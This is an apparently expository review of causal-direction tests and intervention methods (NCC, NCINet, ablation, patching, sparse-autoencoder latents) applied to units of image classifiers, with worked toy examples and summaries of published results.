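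The value of the check depends on how the group used correlation to choose the units, which the paper's single sentence about it doesn't specify. A unit's causal score is 1 minus NCC's output with the unit on the first axis, and its anticausal score is 1 minus the output with the axes swapped. Swapping the axes doesn't change a correlation, so if the group put the correlation into both formulas, the "causal" and "anticausal" lists contained the same units, and no difference could have appeared under any explanation. If the group compared the top and bottom of one ranking, the absolute value of the correlation is a fair test of pooling. The signed correlation isn't, because units with strongly positive and strongly negative correlations would both respond to the object.

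The toy model describes the experiment imperfectly. It treats the score as an average of the units, but the real score comes from a network with two hidden layers. Noise that many units share, such as the effect of a blurred picture, also doesn't average out. The clean result depends, too, on the score reflecting a single property. If half the units respond to the object and half to an independent property of the surroundings, neither direction fits exactly. The variance of an object unit then falls from about 1.33 in the middle of the score's range to about 1 at the ends, and the variance of the score also changes with the unit.

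Pooling would probably affect NCC much as it affects an additive noise test, because the values of the causes in NCC's training data were often more clustered than those of the effects. Most photographs in COCO show no car, so the car score should have a large cluster of low values and a smaller cluster of high ones. A noisy unit that responds to cars would have a smoothed version of the same distribution.

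### Observations that would separate the explanations

Boats would make a good test, because water is a cause of boats being in the scene and a classifier may rely on it heavily. If NCC detects relations between things, it should score units that respond to water as causal for boats. If it detects pooling, and the boat score draws on many water units, it should score them as anticausal. Trains and rails would work equally well. The test would first require identifying which units respond to water or rails. The group's ratios can't be used for this, because they measure only whether a unit depends on the inside or the outside of a box.

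One could also measure how well the other 511 units predict each unit. Pooling implies that units that share information with many others will tend to have high anticausal scores, whether they respond to wheels or to water. If this overlap predicted NCC's scores much better than what each unit responds to, the proxy explanation would be doubtful.

The most direct test would use two sets of computer-generated scenes. In one set, the program lays asphalt first and then places cars at random, with better odds on asphalt. In the other, it places cars first and then lays asphalt at random, with better odds under cars. The researcher would run the same network on both sets. If NCC detects the relation between asphalt and cars, its output for the asphalt unit should move towards "causal" in the first set and "anticausal" in the second. An unchanged output would suggest that NCC is responding to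 how the network measures asphalt and cars. However, large enough measurement errors could hide a real reversal, as the table of asphalt and cars shows, so a clear reversal would be more informative than its absence.

Taking the score from a separate network would not remove the imbalance, because that network would also pool readings of the same object. Human labels would usually make the imbalance worse, because a person's "yes" or "no" tends to be an even cleaner reading of the object. Either change would meet Larochelle's objection, since the units would no longer be causes of the score.

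Screening the scatterplots for confounding would not be enough either. In his thesis, Lopez-Paz trained NCC's predecessor to distinguish a direct causal link from a hidden common cause, and it was right 80% of the time on held-out data from a public competition. But in the toy model, the common cause produces an exact additive noise model from score to unit, which no program given only the two numbers can distinguish from a direct link.

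### How photographers and search terms shape the data

Photographs may also create or distort relations between objects and their surroundings. The setting is one confounder, since towns have both asphalt and cars. Camera distance is another, and it is specific to photographs. When a photographer steps closer to a car, the wheels get larger and sharper and the road leaves the frame. The wheel unit and the car score may then both rise while the asphalt unit falls, even though nothing in the street has changed.

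Photographers don't choose the distance or the angle at random. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) uses the term "photographer bias" for the habit of placing objects of interest near the centre of the picture. *Corner Cases* (2025) notes that the usual practice of testing classifiers on a central crop exploits this habit. Lopez-Paz and colleagues also used a central crop, which tends to keep what the photographer was aiming at and discard its surroundings.

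Lin, Maire and colleagues tried to avoid such pictures when they built COCO. *Microsoft COCO* (2014) explains that a search for "dog" mostly returns large, centred dogs. They therefore searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for pairs of objects, such as "dog + car", and for pairs of a scene and an object. They also included at most five pictures that one photographer had taken within a short time. The photographs in COCO are much more crowded, with 7.7 labelled objects each on average, against 3.0 in ImageNet and 2.3 in Pascal VOC.

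This remedy has a cost for causal inference, because a photograph's chance of entering the collection now depends on two things at once. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *On the Identifiability and Estimation of Functional Causal Models*, work out what different kinds of selection do to a direction test:

- If selection depends only on the cause, the relation between cause and effect stays as it was, and the test can proceed as usual.
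- If selection depends only on the effect, the noise is typically no longer independent of the cause. A method that models the selection can still find the direction in nearly all cases, but an ordinary additive noise model will generally not fit.
- If selection depends on both, the direction is generally impossible to recover, because a flexible enough selection rule can make either direction fit any data.

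Searching for a street and a car together selects images based on both the asphalt and the car, and NCC was not trained on even the milder cases of such selection.

The experiment added a selection step by using only photographs that show at least one of the twenty categories. Suppose there were two categories, cars and dogs, each present in half of all photographs independently of the other. If we discard the quarter with neither, every remaining photograph without a car has a dog, while only half of those with a car do. Cars and dogs are now negatively related, though neither affects the other. With twenty categories, the distortion is smaller for any one pair but applies to every pair. A picture with a low car score is more likely to show something else on the list, which is part of the reason units that respond to dogs or sofas will vary with the car score.

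A unit may respond to several unrelated things. If one responds to both wheels and dinner plates, its response to plates adds noise when it is plotted against the car score. The noisier the unit, the cleaner the car score looks by comparison, and the more likely a direction test is to label the unit an effect of cars.

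## Checks on images where the causal direction is known

NCC's accuracy on the units of a classifier is unknown because nobody has established the true causal direction for each unit. Some researchers have therefore tested direction-finding on images they made or selected so that they knew in advance which of two things was the cause.

### A photograph and its stylised copy

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues wanted to find the causal direction between two individual things, such as a painting and its forgery. A direction test needs many pairs of values, but here there is only one painting and one forgery. Their solution was to measure both in many random but matching ways. A *proxy variable* W is a random source of information about the two things, x and y. A *proxy projection* π turns one draw of W and one of the two things into a number:

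A = π(W, x) and B = π(W, y).

Each draw of W gives one point (A, B), and many draws give a scatterplot that an ordinary test of causal direction can be run on. If the test indicates that A causes B, one concludes that x caused y. This works only if the scatterplot has the same causal footprint as the relation between x and y, which depends on choosing W and π well.

For an original image and its copy, W is the position of a small square patch, and the projection adds up the pixel values inside it. A is the brightness of the patch in the original, and B is its brightness in the copy. The group used 14 photographs and 34 copies that a style-transfer algorithm had made from them. For each copy, they sampled 1,024 patches and ran an additive noise test, which correctly identified the original as the cause in 80% of cases.

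They also explain why a trace of the causal direction might remain after the measurement. If each pixel in a patch of the copy depends only on the total brightness of that patch in the original, plus independent noise, then B is a function of A plus noise, which is an additive noise model. Real stylisation satisfies this assumption only roughly, since it also depends on shapes and textures.

If the 34 copies were independent, guessing would do this well about once in 2,400 attempts, but they were all made from 14 photographs by one algorithm. If the algorithm gives all its copies a common property, such as extra fine texture, a test that responds to that property could be right on most of them and still be useless on other images.

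The group also shuffled eight frames from a video of ink mixing with water. They tested the causal direction between every pair of frames, then sorted the frames so that causes came before effects. This gave the true order out of 40,320 possible orders. However, because ink spreads steadily, a test that responded only to how far the ink had spread would produce either the true order or its exact reverse, so the probability of success by luck could be closer to one half.

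An earlier and larger test on video was less encouraging. In *Seeing the Arrow of Time*, Pickup, Pan and colleagues (2014) tried to tell whether each of 180 YouTube clips was running forwards or backwards. One method tracks moving points and predicts each point's velocity from its previous two velocities. If the clip is running forwards, the prediction errors should be independent of the earlier velocities, because a new disturbance affects only later motion.

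With strict criteria, this method classified only 5 clips, 4 of them correctly. With looser criteria it classified 101 and got 58 right, and guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve. Its accuracy was also close to chance when the unclear cases were included. The same group trained a classifier on forward and reversed clips, and it was right on 75% to 90% of each test set, using local patterns of motion such as splashes. The clips therefore contained plenty of evidence about the direction of time, but little of it was in the form the additive noise test needs.

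The largest experiment by Rojas-Carulla and colleagues used words instead of images. Crowd workers wrote 10,000 pairs such as "virus" and "death", and 20 other workers judged the causal direction of each pair. The group kept the 1,970 pairs on which at least 18 workers agreed. Here W is a random vocabulary word, and the best projection estimated how likely W is to appear near "virus" or near "death" in Wikipedia.

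RCC, the predecessor of NCC, found the right causal direction for 75% of held-out word pairs. Always choosing the word that usually comes first in a sentence scored 59%. A classifier that treated every vocabulary word as a separate clue reached 85%, though the researchers suspect it learned biases in the dataset. RCC also learned from labelled word pairs, so its 75% doesn't show how well a test trained only on artificial scatterplots, as NCC was, would do.

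Even when such a verdict is right, it applies to x and y, not to the measurements. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues warn that changing A need not change B. For example, overwriting the measured brightness of a patch in the photograph does not change the stylised copy.

### Attributes with a chosen causal relation

*Do Learned Representations Respect Causal Relationships* (2022) comes closer to the question about units, because it tests numbers that networks have learned. Wang and Boddeti began with two image collections. 3D Shapes has 480,000 computer-generated pictures of an object in a room, labelled for properties such as floor hue and wall hue. CASIA-WebFace has 494,414 photographs of faces, to which they added labels such as whether the mouth is open and whether the forehead is visible.

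To make floor hue the "cause" of wall hue, they drew a floor hue, drew a wall hue from probabilities that depended on the floor hue, and then picked a picture with that combination. Repeating this gave a sample with a chosen relation between the two labels. They built other samples in which wall hue caused floor hue, a hidden common cause was added, or there was no causal link. They did the same with the forehead and mouth in the face pictures.

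This procedure fixes the order in which a computer draws the labels, but for some choices of probabilities, that order cannot be inferred from the labels. Suppose there are only two hues, equally common on floors, and the wall matches the floor in 80% of the pictures. Each combination is then equally likely whether the computer drew the floor hue or the wall hue first. Wang and Boddeti therefore checked their samples with a direction test for category labels, which compares how much randomness a model needs in each direction. They acknowledge that the samples do not reflect how the attributes are really related.

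They then trained a separate network to predict each attribute and used the activations just before its final layer as the learned representation. If floor hue causes wall hue in the sample, a direction test on the two representations should find the same causal direction.

NCINet is a new test built for this purpose. Like NCC, it learns from artificial data and averages over the points it receives, but each point is a pair of vectors instead of a pair of numbers. It also predicts each vector from the other and compares the errors. Another component discourages reliance on clues about which family of functions generated the data. NCINet outputs one of three answers: X causes Y, Y causes X, or neither.

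Wang and Boddeti tested NCINet on unfamiliar mechanisms by training it on four of five families of functions and testing it on the fifth, leaving out each family in turn. It was right 75.17% of the time on average, compared with 71.16% for a version of NCC adapted to handle vectors and choose among three answers, and 71.43% for comparing prediction errors. The additive noise test scored 32.81%, about the same as guessing among three answers. NCINet's lead over NCC came mostly from linear functions and neural networks, and NCC did better on two of the other three families. Using 1,000 points instead of 100 did not improve NCINet's average accuracy.

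For the images, they split each set of representations into subsets and calculated the share in which the test's result matched the relation between the labels. They call this share *causal consistency*.

| Relation in the sample | NCINet, shapes | NCC, shapes | NCINet, faces | Prediction errors, faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Y causes X | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
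| X causes Y, with a hidden common cause | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| Y causes X, with a hidden common cause | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| No causal link (two versions) | 0.83, 0.79 | 0.00, 0.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |

NCINet's answers mostly agree with the labels, with one striking failure on faces. The subsets used for each entry all come from the same sample of images, so 0.89 does not mean that NCINet would be right on 89% of new causal relations. No single row is enough to judge a method. In the last column, comparing prediction errors scored perfectly on faces without a causal link because it answered "neither" almost every time.

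NCC had the opposite problem on 3D Shapes. It never output "neither" when there was no causal link, even though its training had included such cases. This is worrying for single units, because many of them probably have little to do with any given object. A test that still assigns them a direction will wrongly label them as causes or effects.

NCINet's consistency rose during training, then fell on both training and test images once the networks overfitted, meaning that they fitted their training images at the expense of new ones. The relation between the labels had not changed, so the verdicts must also depend on how well the networks had learned.

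Agreement was much weaker when Wang and Boddeti used the face photographs without resampling. They looked at smiling and the visibility of the eyes, which a smile can narrow. The test on the labels suggested a weak effect of smiling on the eyes. About 20% of the subsets of representations agreed, and the rest showed no causal relation. On CelebA, another collection of faces, NCINet agreed with the labels in 82% of subsets for smiling and narrow eyes, while NCC agreed in 1%.

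In both cases the "correct" direction came from another direction test, so the scores measure agreement between two tests. Labels on natural face images are also an uncertain standard. *Shadow Datasets, New challenging datasets for Causal Representation Learning* (2023) reports that CelebA's labels for gender, smiling, eyes and mouth are inconsistent with the causal graph researchers had proposed for them.

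### From whole representations to single units

Wang and Boddeti's results show that representations learned from images can keep a footprint of the relation between labels, at least when that relation is strong, so a classifier's units could keep one too. But their experiment avoids the main difficulty with the class score, which is that the network computes it from those units. They used a separate network for each attribute, and neither representation fed into the other. Training had also made each representation a good measure of its own attribute, whereas a class score pools many units and is probably much less noisy than any one of them.

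A vector also contains more information than a unit. In *Vector Causal Inference between Two Groups of Variables*, Wahl, Ninad and Runge (2022) infer the causal direction between two vectors from how the components within and across them depend on one another. A single unit has no components to compare. NCINet's success with whole vectors is therefore weak evidence of how accurate a test would be with only one of their numbers.

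Finally, the chosen relations were between labels in a selected set of finished pictures. A red floor didn't cause a wall to be red the way a car causes a shadow on the road. The experiment usefully shows that a test can detect the sampling procedure through the networks, but it doesn't show that ordinary photographs contain comparable evidence about asphalt and wheels.

Even separate training doesn't guarantee that a representation measures only its own attribute. Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift*, trained a network on artificial data in which one yes-or-no property, A, determined another, B, except in 1% of the training examples, where they set B at random. The network predicted A with 99.97% accuracy on ordinary data but only 58.56% when B was random, because it had learned to use B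 as a shortcut. Its representations of A and B also remained strongly dependent when B was random, although A and B were then independent. A wheel unit that partly responds to asphalt would similarly mix an effect of cars (wheels) with a cause (asphalt).

In *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe what a good proxy would need. They treat learned representations as measurements, so an arrow between two representations stands for an arrow between the things they measure. A representation measures one thing exclusively if, once that thing is known, the other causal variables provide no further information about the representation. Checking this requires the true values of all the variables, which can be available for computer-generated scenes but don't come with photographs.

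A unit that responds only to wheels may still not be enough for a direction test, because it could respond on a distorted scale, which can destroy the additive noise the test relies on. Yao and colleagues similarly point out that measuring a variable up to a nonlinear rescaling is generally not enough to estimate the size of a causal effect.

### Tests since 2023

The later experiment most similar to the original contradicts its result. Villegas-Jimenez, Flores-Araiza and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Scoring Medical Image Explanations*, trained an 18-layer ResNet to recognise six types of kidney stone from 366 photographs. They retrained NCC and applied it to the 512 units. For four of the six types, the units with the highest causal scores depended more on the stone than those with the highest anticausal scores. They suggest that this may be due to the small dataset or the lower accuracy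 of their NCC, which was right on 72% of the Tübingen pairs.

There was no list of correct directions to check against, but most of them can be inferred from what the photographs show. A stone's composition affects its colour and texture, and each stone is photographed against a uniform background. Hardly anything visible could be a cause of the stone's type, so almost every relevant feature should be anticausal. Taking the top 1% of causal scores still gives about five "causal" units, however low those scores are.

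Other recent work in *causal representation learning* tries to discover both the causal variables behind a set of images and the arrows between them. Some tests check only the variables, not the arrows. In *Predictive Self-Supervised Learning Provably Identifies Stochastic Signals under Nuisance* (2026), for instance, an 18-layer ResNet recovered most of the factors that linked pairs of computer-generated images. *Causal Representation Learning Made Identifiable by Grouping of Observational Variables* (2023) did compare arrows with a known graph. Its method sometimes returned the graph with every arrow reversed, so the researchers scored whichever orientation matched the known graph better. That is reasonable for judging which variables are connected, but it discards the information needed to tell causes from effects.

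Methods that succeed on computer-generated images may also fail on camera images. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, photographed a coloured light through two rotating polarising filters. They controlled the three colour intensities and two filter angles, so they knew the true variables and the relations they had imposed between them. One method's estimated graph differed from the true graph by 2 arrows on simulated images and by an average of 7.6 on real ones, probably because the simulated images had no noise. Two other methods failed on both kinds of image.

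*CAUSAL3D* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) provides more varied test material, with 19 computer-generated scenes whose equations are known. In one, a spring's stretch equals the weight on it divided by its stiffness. The accuracy of causal discovery methods generally fell as the number of variables rose from two to five, even when the methods received the true values instead of the images.

*Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports the most encouraging result on direction. It used simple computer-generated pictures of balls and a seesaw, and its variables were four yes-or-no events, such as whether a ball was in a tray or whether a hidden ball had come into view. The method correctly recovered every causal arrow between them. These events are more like "a wheel is in view" than a floor's hue is, and the arrows come from how the program builds each scene, not from selecting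 finished pictures. But the test covered only one causal graph, and the method took the pictures as 16-by-16 grids of black or white cells and learned its own variables instead of using a classifier's units.

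## Changing the scene or the unit and watching what follows

A direction test has to infer cause and effect from unedited photographs, but anyone who can edit the scene or the network can run an experiment instead. To learn whether a car's presence changes a unit, they can render the same street with and without a car and compare the unit's values. To learn whether the unit changes the car score, they can overwrite the unit's value and let the rest of the network run as usual. The score may hardly change even if the unit responds strongly to the car.

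### Two differences of averages

The effect of the car on a unit *u* is

E[u | do(car present)] − E[u | do(car absent)],

where E stands for an average over scenes. The "do" marks an intervention, here adding or removing the car. The effect of the unit on the car score *s* is

E[s | u unchanged] − E[s | do(u = r)],

where *r* is a value that the researcher picks. Setting *r* to zero or to the unit's average is an ablation. Researchers also copy *r* from another photograph, which they call patching.

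In an invented example with two rendered streets, the car score is 1.5 times the wheel unit's activation plus 0.5 times the asphalt unit's activation, minus 3.

| Scene | Wheel unit | Asphalt unit | Car score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street 1 with a car | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Street 1 without it | 0.2 | 2.6 | −1.4 |
| Street 2 with a car | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Street 2 without it | 0.4 | 2.0 | −1.4 |

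Adding the car raises the wheel unit by 2.8 in one street and 2.0 in the other, an average of 2.4. It lowers the asphalt unit by 0.5 on average, because the car hides part of the road.

In the two pictures with cars, setting the wheel unit to zero lowers the score by 1.5 × 2.7, or 4.05, and setting the asphalt unit to zero lowers it by 0.5 × 1.8, or 0.9. So the asphalt unit raises the car score, even though adding a car lowers the unit's value. Adding a car raises the score by 3.6 through the wheel unit and lowers it by 0.25 through the asphalt unit, a net increase of 3.35, which is the average of the last column.

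The size of an ablation effect depends on *r*. If the wheel unit averages 0.9 over ordinary photographs, replacing its value with that average lowers the score by only 2.7.

Comparing ordinary photographs could give a very different result for the asphalt unit. Suppose it averages 1.8 in photographs with cars and 0.7 in photographs without them, because many of those without cars show beaches and kitchens. The difference is +1.1, whereas the effect of adding a car is −0.5.

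### Editing pictures

*Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) defines what it means for something in an image to cause a response, such as a person's answer or the firing of a neuron. In its main example, one hidden coin toss decides whether a picture has a vertical bar, and another decides whether it has a horizontal bar. The response is more likely if there is a horizontal bar, and also if the coin for the vertical bar came up heads. Both bars predict the response equally well in unaltered pictures. But drawing a vertical bar into a finished picture doesn't change how the coin landed, so it doesn't affect the response, and only the horizontal bar is a cause.

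They then trained a network to make the smallest edit that would switch the response on or off. When it had learned only from unedited pictures, about 40% of its edits failed. They tried out its edits, added the results to its training data and trained it again. After twenty rounds, 6% of its edits failed. A network can evidently predict well on ordinary pictures and still be wrong about what an edit will do.

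In another experiment, the edits had to turn one handwritten digit into another, and people recruited online judged whether the edits had worked. The success rate rose over the rounds, but so did the size of the edits, because turning a 9 into a convincing 0 requires changing whole strokes.

Chalupka and colleagues assume that the response comes after the image and is not represented in it. This is true of a label or a unit's value, but not of the physical car, which existed before the image and caused the wheels to appear in it. Their framework therefore excludes anticausal features, which are effects of the response.

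A network's output is determined by the pixels, so no hidden variable can affect it by another route. But confounding is possible when we ask how objects such as cars and bicycles affect the output, because these tend to appear together. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) imagine a bicycle classifier trained on photographs in which cars and bicycles are strongly correlated. If editing out the cars barely changes the classifier's output, it doesn't rely on cars, despite the correlation.

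Their measure is the first formula above, with the classifier's output for a category in place of the unit's value. They tested it on images where they could change one property and keep everything else the same. In one set, the classifier had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, and the researchers changed the bar's colour. In another, it had to tell bathrooms from showers, and they pasted in an object cut from a COCO photograph or left it out. In a third, it had to sort celebrity faces into women and men, and they used an image generator to add or remove blonde hair, so those effects are approximate.

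| Images and property | Share with the property in each class | Effect of the edit | Difference in unedited images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, red | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Bars, red | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Rooms, pasted object | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Rooms, pasted object | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Faces, blonde hair | 60% and 40% | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Faces, blonde hair | 99% and 1% | 0.52 | 0.75 |

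The classifiers relied on the property when it was an almost perfect clue, but the correlation in the unedited images overstated the effect every time. In a further test, where 90% of the bars in one class and 10% in the other were red, the network did not use colour at all. The two rooms also had to be easy to confuse, because with more distinct ones the classifier learned not to use the pasted object.

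Most photographs don't come with a program that can redraw them, so Goyal and colleagues also trained their own generators to make the edits. Generating both versions of a picture from scratch worked well, giving 0.59 for the second row of the table, where the true effect was 0.58. Starting from a real picture and changing only its colour gave 0.30. They warn that a generator trained on biased pictures may pick up the bias, and add a car when asked for a bicycle. As a safeguard, they suggest measuring the effect of a made-up property that can't matter. In their test on coloured digits, that effect was a reassuring 0.003, though a generator could pass this check and still make the mistake with cars and bicycles.

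Researchers who edit a car out of an image also have to decide whether to remove its shadow too. A unit that responds to shadows would change only if the shadow is removed, so two careful researchers could get opposite answers about the same unit.

The sign of the change matters too. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say in *What is Missing?* that a unit encodes the absence of something if adding that thing to the image lowers the unit's value. Such a unit needs only a negative weight from an earlier unit that detects the thing, and another input that keeps its value up when the thing is missing. A classifier can use these units to tell similar categories apart, for instance by treating the snout of another breed as evidence against an Irish setter. The usual explanation methods tend to miss this because they identify what is present in pictures of setters, while the other breed's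 snout appears in pictures of other dogs. The blackout ratios of Lopez-Paz and colleagues would also miss it, because they use absolute changes and so treat a unit that falls when a car appears the same as one that rises.

A unit's value can be highest at one spot in a picture because of something elsewhere in it. In an example from *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025), a unit that the researchers named "Despair" peaks on a patch of background floor but responds to pills spilled elsewhere. They found the pills by tracing the unit's value back through the network's weights to the pixels, which is quicker than editing each patch in turn but less direct.

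### Switching off units

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) ran the best-known experiment on how units affect scores, reported in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*. Their network sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place, such as ski resorts and bedrooms. They studied its last convolutional layer, which has 512 units. Each unit outputs a grid of values, one for each position in the picture.

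They first gave the units labels. For each unit, they marked the positions where its value was in its top 1%, then compared the marked area with the areas that another program had outlined for 1,825 concepts. The overlap score is the area in both divided by the area in either. Counting any overlap of at least 4% as a match, the units matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. That is a low threshold, but even a unit with a 9% overlap for aeroplanes was informative. Its value distinguished aeroplanes from other objects in ImageNet with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, although nobody had labelled aeroplanes in the network's training data.

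Such a label is based on correlation. To find out what the units do, Bau and colleagues set them to zero one at a time and noted how much worse the network became at recognising each kind of place. For ski resorts, the four units that mattered most respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The researchers then removed whole groups of units and tested the network on new photographs.

| Units set to zero | Ski resorts against other places | All 365 kinds of place |
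|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| Guessing | 50% | 0.27% |

The network relies on 20 units for nearly all of its ability to recognise ski resorts, and removing them does not make it noticeably worse at recognising anything else. Results were similar for the other kinds of place. Removing the 20 most important units for a place left an average accuracy of 53.0% for that place, while removing the other 492 instead lowered average accuracy by only 3.6 points.

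Zeroing a unit affects everything downstream of it. In *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Ahmad, Béreux and colleagues (2024) instead weaken or cut particular connections. They start at the output for one category and cut each connection to it from the last hidden layer. For many images of that category, they calculate the effect as the score with the connection cut minus the score with it intact. If a t-test shows that the average effect differs from zero at the 5% level, and the score falls, they call the unit critical. They then move back a layer, cut only the connections that lead to critical units, and repeat this towards the pixels. This avoids testing every possible route through the network, which would take far too long.

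They applied the method to four networks trained on ImageNet, including an 18-layer ResNet. To check its stability, they ran it 1,000 times, multiplying the connections by various numbers up to about a half instead of cutting them. Between 98% and 100% of the critical units appeared in every run. When they masked the critical units for a category, starting with the most important, accuracy on that category fell sharply before they had masked a fifth of them. Masking half of the critical units removed at most 3.8% of a network's units on average.

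The stability check shows that the choice of multiplier hardly matters, but it is weaker evidence that every unit on the list is important. With enough images, even a tiny effect will pass a t-test, and if 512 units had no effect, about 26 would still pass at the 5% level. The masking test is better evidence, but it mostly concerns the units at the top of the list.

### What a unit responds to and what it changes

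In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) borrow two terms from neuroscience. A unit's receptive field is what it responds to in the input, and its projective field is how it affects the output. A unit's value reflects only its receptive field. Its *contribution* combines the two, and can be negative even when the value is high, because a strongly active unit may count against the category.

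They used integrated gradients to calculate contributions in a 50-layer ResNet for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. This method moves from a baseline to the actual values in small steps and adds up how much each unit changes the score along the way, so that the contributions sum to the score. In every layer they examined, the contributions were concentrated in fewer units than the activity was. Many units therefore respond to an image without much affecting how the network classifies it.

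Melander and colleagues then looked for groups of units whose contributions rise and fall together, and ablated the group most closely tied to each category. For black widow spiders, removing 2% of the units in a layer greatly reduced accuracy on that category and left the others largely unaffected. Ablating groups found from activity alone was less effective, and it took more units to make the network stop recognising the category. The same held for a vision transformer, though ablation was less effective there overall.

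Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared the two kinds of intervention. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's values as a longer list of numbers, called latents, most of which are zero for any given input. The hope is that each latent will stand for one recognisable thing. Sharma trained a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 latents on a classifier that recognises 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy, and picked eight latents that responded to parts such as landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. For each of these, Sharma took the 50 image patches where the latent's value was highest, and either blurred the area around the patch or set the latent to zero throughout the image.

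| Intervention | Average fall in the correct class score | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur around the chosen patch | 4.50 | 22.0% |
| Blur around a random patch | 1.07 | 4.5% |
| Set the chosen latent to zero | 0.10 | 0% |
| Set a random latent to zero | 0.00 | 0% |

The latent for the rear landing gear of a Boeing 737 is the closest example here to a wheel unit. Blurring the area around the landing gear lowered the score by 4.3, while zeroing the latent lowered it by 0.07. The blurred area covers up to 9 of the picture's 49 patches, so blurring it removes much more than the landing gear and presumably changes many other latents. Sharma attributes the gap to the classifier spreading its evidence over many latents and positions. The exact ratio means little because the test used only one classifier and eight latents chosen by hand. But the result does show that a latent can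 track landing gear, and the area around the landing gear can matter, without the classifier depending on that latent.

Researchers have studied this split most closely in language models. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives two scores to latents from every layer of two Gemma 2 models. Both scores use a list of the 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) that the latent's weights most favour in the output. The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. The output score measures how much turning up the latent raises the model's probability of producing a token from the list.

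Few latents had both a high input score and a high output score. One in layer 8 responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but an output score of almost zero. One in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and turning it up makes the model write about hair. Latents in the first half of the network mostly had high input scores, and those in the last third had high output scores. When Arad and colleagues used latents to steer a model's writing towards a topic, discarding those with low output scores improved the results two- to threefold.

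*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses the model's weights to separate the tokens that a latent recognises from the tokens it promotes. Similarly, *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the latents most correlated with a behaviour are not the best ones for changing it.

The scores don't carry over to image classifiers, because a language model reads and writes the same tokens, whereas a classifier takes in pixels and returns categories. The general lesson probably still applies. Lopez-Paz and colleagues measured how pixels affect units but didn't ablate the units, so their experiment doesn't show which of them the car score depends on.

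### How interventions mislead

As with the blacked-out boxes, an edited picture may be so unlike the training data that the network reacts to the edit itself. Black pixels are often used to represent missing content, but Hesse and colleagues point out that black can have its own meaning in natural images. A black rectangle on a road might look like a tunnel entrance. Sharma used blur because it leaves no sharp edges, and also blurred random patches for comparison. Blurring a random patch lowered the score by about a quarter as much as blurring the chosen area. Without that comparison, the whole 4.50 drop would have seemed to come from the aircraft part.

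The same thing can happen inside the network. When Arad and colleagues turned the "hair" latent up too far, the model wrote "hair" over and over, but this doesn't show that the latent causes repetition at its normal values. Setting a unit to zero can be just as extreme if its value normally lies between 5 and 8. Setting it to its average is safer, and patching guarantees a value that does occur. But even a patched value may never occur alongside the other units' values, as when one copies a wheel unit's value from a picture of a car park into a picture of a beach.

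When two units can stand in for each other, ablating them one at a time can make it seem that neither matters. Suppose two units respond to wheels, both have the value 1.5, and the car score is twice the larger of them minus 1, which gives 2. Setting either unit to zero leaves the score at 2 because the other is still 1.5, but setting both to zero drops it to −1.

If the score instead depends on the smaller of the two values, adding up the single effects overstates the combined effect. Setting either unit to zero lowers the score by 3, and so does setting both to zero, but the single effects add up to 6.

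Whether the effects of ablating several units add up depends on what comes after the units. In the ResNet as He and colleagues built it, each class score is a weighted sum of the 512 numbers, so the effects add up. Lopez-Paz and colleagues put a network with two hidden layers between the units and the score, so the effects may not add up there. Bau and colleagues ranked units by their individual effects, which could have missed interchangeable ones. Their group ablations suggest that the ranking missed little, because the top 20 units were enough to recognise ski resorts almost as well as before.

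### What each kind of evidence supports

Joshi and colleagues sort claims about the inside of a network into three levels, which they take from Judea Pearl's work on causation. Observations support claims about association. Interventions support claims about what a change does on average, under the conditions tested. Claims about what would have happened in a particular case are counterfactual, and need a model of what stays fixed when something else changes. Evidence from one level doesn't establish a claim at the next. Applied to a wheel unit, their scheme looks like this:

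| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The unit is high in photographs with cars | One can predict cars from the unit | Whether the network uses the unit |
| Zeroing the unit lowers the car score on average | The unit affects the score in photographs like these | Whether other units could do the same job, and whether the result holds for other photographs |
| In this photograph, the car score would have been negative without the unit | The score depended on the unit in this case | Whether it does in any other photograph |

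They wrote about language models, and they regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled data. Image classifiers are somewhat easier to test because they normally give the same answer to the same photograph every time. An experimenter can run the classifier again with a single unit changed and see what the score would have been, but must specify whether later units may respond to the change or must keep their old values. Counterfactuals about the scene are much harder to test unless the scene is rendered, because nobody can photograph the same street at the same moment both with and without the car.

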